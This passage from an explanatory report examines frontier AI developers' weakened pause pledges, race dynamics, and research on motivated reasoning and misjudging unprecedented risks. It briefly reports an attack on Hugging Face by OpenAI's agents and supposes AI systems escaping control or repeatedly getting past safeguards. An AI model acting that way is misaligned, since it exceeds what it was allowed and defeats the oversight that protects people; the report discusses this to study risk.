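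Still, a promise like this may be more credible than the one it replaced. In a stag hunt, a company that has promised to slow down if its rivals do has little reason to break that promise. The terms also give careful rivals a reason to show Anthropic what they are doing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

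Other developers had already written similar conditions into their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

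Meta's condition is less obvious. METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the danger. But Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enabled such an attack.

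OpenAI's condition lets it weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's requires it to strengthen its safeguards when rivals are careful. But in a close race with one careless developer, both companies could justify carrying on.

### How many pledges have survived?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. METR's review found that 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, although the deadline had passed in February. Only nine companies had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight had stated conditions for halting development. These figures do not show whether the companies complied with what they wrote.

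The count also came before Anthropic's change of policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous thresholds. Some cited their competitors' conduct. Reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

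The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, based on 37 indicators, and averaged their grades. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, came mostly from public documents, along with answers to the institute's own survey.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
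| Meta | D+ | C− | F |

The grades are imprecise. Experts chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how they reached them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Four companies didn't answer the survey. Mistral, the French company that came last, complained that the approach penalises developers who release their models for anyone to modify.

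The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Anthropic announced and explained its change. But a weaker pledge isn't evidence that a company has already passed a danger threshold without the promised safeguards. When it changed the policy, Anthropic said it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and letting careless rivals set the pace.

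### Does it help if only one company keeps its promise?

Anthropic argues that one company pausing on its own could make the world less safe. Some people who share its fears agree, and think that a company can make such a dramatic gesture only once, so it should wait until the danger is clear enough to persuade governments and rivals. Others answer that a leading company could pause for a few months without losing much of its lead, and that doing so would show politicians that the warnings were sincere.

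A company's pause can help even without advance promises from rivals if it puts pressure on other developers or governments to act. Anthropic says rivals copied its first framework, which offers some support for this. However, a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing. In Gan's model, one company's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule would.

Whether one company's caution helps when its rivals are careless probably depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will provide it. If a rival has already released such a model, Anthropic's safeguards against this misuse achieve little. Caution still helps against loss of control, because a rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's own systems safer, and each additional system is another that could escape.

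Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has a separate 1% chance. The total risk is nearly 6%, or 5% if Anthropic stops. To do more good than harm by staying in the race, Anthropic would have to reduce the rival's risk to about 4%, for example by publishing safety methods that the rival adopts. If Anthropic's system were as dangerous as the rival's, staying would be justified only if it eliminated the rival's risk. So Anthropic's argument is much stronger if its systems are far safer than its rivals' and the rivals use its research. Nobody has measured whether either condition holds.

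Anthropic has at least promised to publish a report if it decides that the industry's risks are high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to them is small. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and explain the benefits of going ahead. If its small contribution plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, must approve the report.

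Schelling suggested building trust through a series of small steps instead of one large promise. Suppose that two donors each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they split the money into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Developers could similarly start with short delays and extend them only as rivals follow, provided they can see whether the rivals have slowed down.

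### Breaking a promise and changing one's mind

A company that learns something important should be free to revise its plans. But a promise is supposed to withstand some changes in circumstances. Someone who promises to repay a loan even if money is tight can't later cite a lack of money as new information.

Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy fall on both sides of this line. Nobody in 2023 could be sure how hard tests of dangerous capabilities would be to interpret, so the company had a fair reason to revise thresholds that proved ambiguous. Competition was easier to foresee. An unconditional pledge to pause matters most when rivals keep going, which is when Anthropic no longer promises to pause. This part of the change looks more like the government giving in and protecting the flood plain than like learning from new evidence.

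To its credit, the company changed its policy openly and before the hardest test arrived, rather than secretly breaking it. But early notice does not help people who had already relied on the promise, including employees who joined because of it and outsiders who defended the company's decision to build frontier models.

An outsider can judge a revision by checking whether the company said in advance what would change its mind, and whether it tightens its rules as well as loosening them. Anthropic did both in 2024. An outsider can also check who has the power to release the company from its promise. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the company can release itself. The most convincing evidence that such promises hold would be a company that reached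 a threshold, lacked the safeguards, and stopped despite a large loss.

The law can make it harder to break a promise quietly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which gives them something like Schelling's right to be sued. But the developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them as long as they publish the new version and explain why. A company could therefore avoid a penalty for breaking its own rules by openly weakening them first.

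## Do developers believe what it suits them to believe?

Every reason Anthropic gave for dropping its unconditional pledge to pause supported continuing development, which also suited the company. The reasons may still be good, and the people who gave them probably believe them. But sincere people can still engage in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want to reach. If developers reason like this, they could race into a disaster without lying.

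### Building a case for the welcome conclusion

People can't believe whatever they like. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different ones. If they can't build a plausible case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

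The psychologist Thomas Gilovich expressed the double standard as two questions, which he later repeated with Dawson and Regan in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. When people like a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?", and a little supporting evidence is enough. When they dislike a claim, they ask "Must I believe this?", and most evidence has some flaw that lets them answer no.

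Many such findings have an innocent explanation. A smoker who doubts a report on the dangers of smoking may have thought smoking fairly safe all along, which could be why he smokes. Kunda tried to rule this out by giving people an article that claimed caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand. Women showed it only when the article described a serious risk.

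Wanting to disbelieve something can also make people think better. Dawson and colleagues used a questionnaire to classify 44 students as high or low in emotional volatility, then asked each student to test a claim that everyone of one type in a certain study had died early. Four cards stood for four people in the study, with the person's type on one side and "early death" or "late death" on the other, and the student chose two to turn over. Only the card showing the type named in the claim and the card showing a late death could disprove it. When the claim was about the other type, 10% of students chose those two cards, compared with 46% when it was about their own.

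An AI researcher with a stake in her company may find real holes in an argument that AI will kill everyone. The danger is that she gives much less scrutiny to the argument that her company can handle the technology.

### Money, loyalty and honest estimates

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) tested whether a financial stake alone can change what people believe. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. Students assigned to be "farmers" earned more if the price was high, and "bakers" earned more if it was low. Both also earned a bonus for accuracy. The roles gave them no information about the price, yet the farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 experiments.

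Raising the maximum bonus for accuracy from £1 to £5 did not shrink the bias. The bias was larger when the chart left more room for doubt, and confident students were more biased than hesitant ones. It is uncertain how far a result about a few pounds carries over to a billionaire's fortune, since nobody can run the experiment with stakes that large. But AI risk also leaves plenty of room for doubt, which is the condition that made the bias larger in the experiment.

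Having a client can bias people even when their pay doesn't depend on the client's success. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) had people advise either the buyer or the seller of a company. Each adviser also gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of professors. The professors valued the company at $14 million, while the private estimates averaged $17.6 million for the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million for the buyers' advisers. Advisers paid a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those who shared in their client's gains. Advisers on both sides admitted to some bias, but they put it at less than $1 million.

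In the same paper, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five hypothetical cases. Auditors who imagined that the company under review had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but it came only from a line in the instructions, while the relationship in a real audit can last for years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without knowing it.

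Such biases can stop two sides from reaching a deal that would benefit both. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a $100,000 lawsuit. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge would award, and were rewarded for accuracy. In the 26 pairs that negotiated without further preparation, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle in time, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees.

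Companies negotiating a joint slowdown would face a similar difficulty if each overestimated how careful it was and how likely it was to win. Several developers may each believe that the world is safer with them in front, but at most one of them can be right. Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as believing that no one else will act responsibly. That description fits this pattern, but it would also fit a company that really was more careful than its rivals.

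### How denial spreads through a group

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models how a whole group can ignore a warning that each member has seen. People work on a joint project and learn that it has probably gone bad. Each can accept the news and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on. The group can ignore the warning even though nobody in the model has private information or copies anyone else.

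Let *H* be what everyone gains if the project is good and *L* what everyone loses if it is bad and everyone carries on. A share α of each person's result depends on her own choice, and the remaining 1 − α depends on what the others choose. Carrying on takes effort *c*. Ignoring the news has a downside *m*, which might be the strain of avoiding certain colleagues and reports. People enjoy looking forward to a good future and dread a bad one, and *s* measures how much these feelings matter to them.

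Suppose that the news is bad and that a fraction *d* of the others ignore it. Someone who faces the facts stops, but she still expects to lose (1 − α)*dL* because of the others, and until then she lives with a dread worth *s* × (1 − α)*dL*. If she ignores the news, she looks forward to *H* instead, a hope worth *s* × *H*. In return she pays *m* and *c*, and in the end she loses a further α*L* through her own mistake. She does better to ignore the news if

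*s* × [*H* + (1 − α)*dL*] > *m* + *c* + α*L*.

This version simplifies Bénabou's formula by leaving out discounting and assuming that denial convinces her completely. The fraction *d* appears only on the left, so when more of the others are in denial, the truth is worse to face, while what she loses by ignoring it stays the same. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

The table uses invented numbers, with *H* = *L* = 10, α = 0.2, *m* = *c* = 0.5, and *s* = 0.2.

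| Others who ignore the news | Value of swapping dread for hope | Cost of ignoring the news | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | Face it |
| Half | 2.8 | 3.0 | Face it |
| All | 3.6 | 3.0 | Ignore it |

Everyone facing the facts and everyone ignoring them are both equilibria, so the same people with the same evidence could end up clear-sighted or deluded, depending on what they expect of one another. A person whose result depended only on herself (α = 1) would never ignore the news, since she would lose 11 by doing so and gain only 2.

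Denial does not spread in this way when other people's optimism helps. A football team that overrates its chances may play harder, and each player benefits from the others' enthusiasm. This makes the truth less painful to face, so the players have less reason to avoid it.

Worse news can make a group either more or less prone to denial. If *L* rises by 1 while everyone else is in denial, the benefit to a person of ignoring the news rises by *s*(1 − α) and the harm rises by α. With the numbers above, these increases are 0.16 and 0.2, so sufficiently bad news would end everyone's denial. If each person controlled only a tenth of her own result, the increases would be 0.18 and 0.1, and worse news would make denial more tempting.

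Bénabou concludes that the groups most prone to denial work with new and complex technologies that usually bring gains but carry a small chance of disaster, and have members who cannot easily leave. His best evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2008. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries. They would hardly have done so if they had known that the market was about to crash. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its shares until the last day. Bénabou admits that no one had formally studied this kind of denial within a whole firm or market, so the rest of his evidence comes from case studies and official inquiries.

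### Denial in a race

Bénabou did not write about AI, so what follows is inference. If AI is as dangerous as many insiders say, each developer that carries on makes the future worse for all the others, and one that stops removes only part of the danger. In Gan's model, most of the danger remains when one company holds back, so its staff still have much to dread. They would feel better if they believed the remaining technical problems will be manageable. The more firmly they expect their rivals to continue, the more they need that belief.

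Bénabou's model doesn't fit AI developers exactly. His players all see the same warning, whereas developers keep many of their test results to themselves. His players also don't compete for a prize. A prize would give developers another reason to prefer hopeful beliefs, though a company might also welcome frightening news that made its rivals stop.

Developers would die in a catastrophe too, which gives them a reason to judge the risk accurately but also a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. It therefore doesn't follow that they must be judging the risk carefully, though people sometimes argue this. In Bénabou's model, people become more realistic when their errors would harm them more, but Mayraz found no such effect when he raised the reward for accuracy. Four experiments with 1,116 participants may explain the difference. In them, van der Weele and his colleagues (2022) found that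 people were worse at recognising patterns that could mean an electric shock or a loss of money, and that higher rewards for accuracy reduced this bias only when accuracy depended on mental effort. Developers can test their models more thoroughly, but they can't be certain how a system that nobody has built yet will behave, however much effort they make.

Trust and verification, the usual remedies for a race, would also not help if all the companies underestimated the danger. Motivated reasoning is one way they could all make that mistake at the same time.

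### What experts believe, and where they work

If self-interest shapes beliefs about AI risk, people who work in the industry should worry less than people who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average for each occupation, with some wording shortened. "AGI" here means AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

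| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

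People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to call safety work a waste of time. By far the largest differences were between safety researchers and everyone else. Company pay doesn't easily explain those differences, because most academics don't receive it.

The samples are too small to support much more than that. The averages for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of only seven people, and those for industry are consistent with a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, with which Field was also affiliated. "Industry" covers anyone who works on AI at a company, so it may include nobody from a frontier developer. The survey has no data on pay.

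Field's own explanation for why some experts are less concerned is that they know less about safety research. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with its ideas. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like their own survival. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

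In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts or what is valuable. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are at opposite ends of the table of estimates at the start of this report, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ on questions such as how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

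The paper makes no claim about why its speakers hold their views, and what people say on a podcast need not be how they reached their opinion. Still, its result helps narrow down the possible explanations. If optimists simply cared less about human survival, the dispute would be about values rather than forecasts and causes. Mayraz's results would lead one to expect wishful thinking about forecasts and causes because the evidence on them is thin, but honest people also disagree most where evidence is thin.

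### Who takes the job

An AI company's staff can be unusually optimistic even if the job has never changed anyone's mind, because people who think the work is too dangerous don't apply. Suppose that equally able researchers have estimates of the extinction risk spread evenly from 0% to 40%, and that each is willing to build advanced AI only if their estimate is below 20%. The willing researchers' average estimate would be 10%, half the average of the whole group. If the others all went into safety research, their average would be 30%, three times that of the developers, even if no one was biased.

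Selection can still lead to bad decisions. If the researchers' estimates differ only because of honest random errors, and the true risk is 20%, then everyone who builds AI has underestimated it. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction has often overvalued the prize. A builder who notices that most equally informed people have refused to join her should take that as evidence that her estimate of the risk is too low.

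Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods, think selection explains much of what happened. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they write that some people already worried in 2015 that aligning superintelligence would be as hard as launching a rocket, and that "None of them founded OpenAI". In their view, the founders were people who had found a way to convince themselves that things would be fine. The two say they spoke to many of the companies' leaders beforehand, so these leaders had heard the arguments.

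Yudkowsky and Soares give less weight to money. Researchers at the leading companies earn salaries of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and they see "a grain of truth" in the idea that people might as well get rich if the danger will come anyway. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had realised AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. He added that even if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Wanting to see AI arrive even if it turns out badly is closer to an unusual preference than to a biased belief.

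Shares in the company probably influence developers' beliefs more than salary does. A salary pays for work already done, but shares keep their value only if the company stays competitive, which gives their owner a reason to hope that staying competitive is safe. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's results suggest that loyalty to colleagues would bias developers somewhat even if they owned no shares. No survey has yet compared developers' estimates of the risk with their shareholdings.

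Some insiders' statements count against the simplest version of the charge. Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that more senior employees are more worried, although they presumably own more shares. Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger have given public risk estimates at least as high as the 10% median in the latest AI Impacts survey. Neither pay nor selection seems to have pushed their estimates below the field's, though insiders who speak up may not be typical.

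Motivated reasoning may have affected developers' beliefs about their own company more than their beliefs about the risk. Kunda's account implies that people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't find a plausible way around it, and the arguments that AI could be dangerous are hard to dismiss for someone who has studied them for years. It is much easier to argue that one's own company makes a catastrophe less likely, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had stopped. A researcher can therefore believe that the risk is frighteningly high and still conclude, conveniently, that she should keep working at the company.

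Yudkowsky and Soares see developers' changing reasons for building AI as one sign of motivated belief. AI researchers now often say they keep building because China would otherwise get there first, but people did not give this reason when OpenAI began. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that anyone who sincerely feared both an AI catastrophe and China getting there first would at least raise the idea of a treaty. A conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it change is suspicious. However, circumstances can change too, and Chinese developers were a much smaller presence in 2015. Amodei's 2026 call for other countries to coordinate their pace partly answers the point about a treaty.

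### The same charge against the people who warn

Critics who say the companies' warnings are advertising also suspect self-interest. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree about the past. They suspect that around 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, because some funders believed it more sincerely than the executive did.

A desire to advertise explains vague warnings better than specific ones. A company gains little when one of its own researchers says the company has no plan to align superintelligence, but it may gain from a general statement that AI is powerful and that a responsible firm should therefore lead. A warning is less likely to be advertising if it implies that the company itself should make a sacrifice. Amodei's six-week delay meets this test to a small degree.

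People who warn about AI for a living also have a stake in their conclusion. A safety researcher who decided that the danger was negligible would lose the point of her work, and perhaps her friends and her funding. Someone who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would find it awkward to change his mind. These people have far less money at stake than the founders of AI companies, but even the advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their clients. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, joshdmay argues that among scientists the motive is usually status, not money. Selection also affects the people who warn about AI, since few who think the risk is tiny choose to spend their careers on it.

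Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that the warnings once lowered their status, because people in 2015 gave puzzled looks to anyone who talked seriously about extinction. That counts in favour of those who began early, but less in favour of those who joined after the subject had become respectable and well funded.

Both sides may therefore be biased, but that doesn't mean the truth lies halfway between them. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, argued that a link between cigarettes and lung cancer did not prove that one caused the other, since some gene might cause both. His habit gave people a reason not to trust him on the subject, but it didn't refute his argument. His general point about correlation was sound, and it took evidence about smoking to show that he was wrong about cigarettes.

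Bias affects how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose, with invented figures, that insiders call their work safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. A listener who starts at even odds and hears an insider call the work safe should raise the chance that it is safe only to 53%. If the insider instead calls it dangerous, the listener should raise the chance of danger to 67%. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than reassurance the speaker would give in almost any circumstances. An argument is different, because a listener can check it without knowing who made it.

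### Telling bias from honest disagreement

The best evidence would come from following the same people as their interests change. Researchers could record people's estimates of AI risk before they join a developer, a few years later, and again after they leave and sell their shares. If estimates fell after people joined, compared with similar people who turned down the same job, the job would probably be changing beliefs. If estimates were already low before people joined, selection would be the better explanation.

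Isolated statements are poor evidence of whether developers believe what suits them. In 2015, before he had an AI company, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. In 2026, he denied that his company had taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity. The later statement fits his new interests, but he had also seen eleven years of new evidence. The two statements are also compatible, since the greatest threat to humanity could still have less than a 10% chance of destroying it.

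Biased people also respond unevenly to news. Bénabou describes two experiments in which participants learned how they ranked on intelligence and, in one of them, on looks. They adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random. If they are reasoning honestly, an optimist about AI should therefore become more worried after an incident he had thought unlikely, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and a pessimist should become less worried when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. This test works only if both write down beforehand what they expect. Otherwise they can explain away any event.

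People's personal choices can help show whether they are lying. The mortgage managers bought houses during the bubble, which is good evidence that they weren't lying, but they could have been honestly mistaken or deceiving themselves.

Bargaining research offers a way to measure how much of a disagreement is self-serving. Babcock and colleagues asked the other 23 pairs in their experiment to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the rest, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, because they expected to find it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, which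 would explain why making people consider the weaknesses in their own case helps.

If developers and their critics did this exercise, any disagreement that disappeared would probably have been self-serving. Koçak and colleagues mention a similar earlier project among experts, in which small groups of people with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and converged very little. This suggests that many experts still disagree after seriously considering the other side's case. We don't know whether the same is true of people with large shareholdings in a frontier developer. Anthropic has promised to publish a report if it goes ahead despite high risks across the industry. It could list the weaknesses in its own case there, which would take little effort and might change its decision.

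## Why is an unprecedented danger easy to misjudge even without a motive?

Someone with no shares in an AI company and no job to protect could still badly misjudge the danger, because people make mistakes even when they only want the right answer. Many of these mistakes come from mental shortcuts that work well for familiar risks but badly for one that has never happened.

### Good enough

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s. He argued that people rarely compare every option and pick the best. Instead they "satisfice", which means they set an acceptable standard and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, may set a minimum price and take the first offer that reaches it. In Simon's account, people adjust the standard with experience, so the seller raises her price if good offers come quickly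 and lowers it if none comes.

An AI company has to satisfice too. It cannot test a model in every situation the model will meet, so it releases the model when the results look good enough. If the tests were too lax to catch ordinary bugs, customers complain and the company tests more next time. It cannot learn this way from a flaw that kills everyone, so it has to rely on judgement alone to decide how much testing for that danger is enough.

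### Judging what nobody has seen

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006; final version 2008) describes how people misjudge such dangers. One common shortcut is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether letters such as R appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose the first, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park", but R is more common as the third letter.

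FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of this test, which succeeded in 2016 with about 2,900 people. The explanation for the result is less secure than the result itself. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, journals' tendency to print only positive findings, could account for all 200 significant results in related research on how easy it feels to remember things.

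People on flood plains also seem to rely on what they remember. Many refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and a 1962 study that Yudkowsky quotes found that they treat recent floods as a limit on how bad a flood can be. Dams and levees can make this worse by preventing small floods, because people then take fewer precautions and the rare large flood does so much damage that the average yearly damage rises. Similarly, someone who treats the worst AI accident so far as the limit would expect nothing much worse than the attack on Hugging Face.

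People also respond weakly to the size of a harm, an error known as scope neglect. In 1991 researchers asked about 1,200 shoppers in the US state of Georgia what they would pay for nets to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. Each shopper read that the ponds killed 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The researchers discarded 29% of the responses, mostly because people gave no figure or objected to the question, but other ways of cleaning the data made little difference. Kahneman and his colleagues thought most people pictured one exhausted, oil-soaked bird and put a price on how that image made them feel.

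In another study that Yudkowsky cites, people would pay only four times as much to remove a risk from drinking water when the risk was 600 times as deadly. But when Data Colada, a blog about research methods, repeated a study in which donors had offered about as much to help one child as to help 20, donors did give more for 20. That does not show that donations rise in proportion to the number helped, and *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* describes its own attempt to make donations sensitive to scope as "an unsuccessful quest". An executive who would be devastated by an accident that killed ten people will not feel four million times worse about the 40 million expected deaths from the half-point risk in the earlier example.

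### Growth that looks like a straight line

Fast growth is hard to judge even when the numbers are available. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a March 2020 study in which Americans estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Their estimates formed almost a straight line and understated the growth by 46%.

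In a later experiment, the researchers told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked for a forecast 15 days ahead. At that rate, cases would multiply by 32. Participants who had to estimate each three-day step gave final forecasts 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number, and they were also more willing to support a lockdown.

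Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. In the experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the people who forecast case numbers from a high growth rate expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make the error.

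Suppose that a dangerous AI capability doubles every six months. After two years it will be 16 times its starting level, but someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months will predict only five times, and may plan safeguards for a system less than a third as capable as the real one. AI researchers see exponential charts constantly, so they are probably less prone to this mistake than the officials who regulate them. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a trend in AI may level off, as epidemics do when they run out of people to infect.

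### How bad would extinction be?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which gap was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Someone who counts only the people killed should choose the first gap, but someone who also cares about all the generations that would never exist may well choose the second, and so see extinction as uniquely bad.

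The table shows the share who chose the second gap, among those who had given the expected ranking.

| What participants read | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A description of a very long and happy future, unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

The low figures in the first row are not necessarily mistakes, because a person can reasonably think that extinction is terrible mainly for those it kills. But participants could have worked out most of what was in the reminder themselves, and it still doubled the share in both samples. Many had probably not thought about the future at all, though some may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

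Beliefs about the chance of extinction also affect people's priorities less than one might expect. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. When Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind law and order.

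The researchers then gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of an event by its stakes. The lesson did not change their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk to 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken it. Firm beliefs would not have moved so much after a lesson on arithmetic. Low priority alone does not show poor reasoning, since some participants may have had good reasons for their ranking, such as doubting that extra money would reduce the risk.

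### When the first failure is the last

People usually correct their misjudgements by trial and error. Engineers learned to build safer bridges partly by studying ones that collapsed. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so developers would have to get an AI system that could cause it right before they had ever seen such a system fail completely.

Developers can still learn from smaller failures. OpenAI's staff could investigate the Hugging Face attack because it did limited harm. But those lessons will help with stronger systems only if those systems fail in similar ways. Developers can repeatedly correct a model that is too weak to escape, but they may not get a second attempt with one that can. People who expect the same fixes to work on both have more reason for optimism than people who expect new kinds of failure.

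Without a trial to learn from, people have to rely on calculations and expert judgement, which can be wrong even when the experts are confident. Yudkowsky gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test that produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. He also describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. That would happen less than 1% of the time if the engineers had judged their uncertainty well and erred independently.

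A good safety record is only weak evidence against an unprecedented danger. Suppose someone thinks a technology is equally likely to carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction or no risk at all. Ten years without a disaster should lower her estimate that it is dangerous only from 50% to 47%. If the technology was much weaker during those years, they are even weaker evidence.

A gamble with a small chance of ruin looks like success most of the time. Yudkowsky describes a bet with a 98% chance of winning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. On average it loses about $10 a round, yet a player has a better than even chance of winning 30 rounds in a row. He also cites a trader who made nearly $80 million over six years without a bad quarter and then lost $300 million at once.

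Near misses can be even more misleading than an uneventful record. If an AI system repeatedly gets past a developer's other safeguards and a final barrier stops it 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that the barrier will hold all of the first ten times. Those ten incidents would show that the other safeguards keep failing and that everything depends on one barrier, which still has a 1-in-20 chance of failing next time. But staff may conclude that the barrier always works, and organisations can come to treat such incidents as routine.

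### One optimist is enough

Misjudgements matter more when several actors can each take the same irreversible step. Suppose that five companies could each release a system that is too dangerous to release. Each wants only what is best for the world, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one company releases it.

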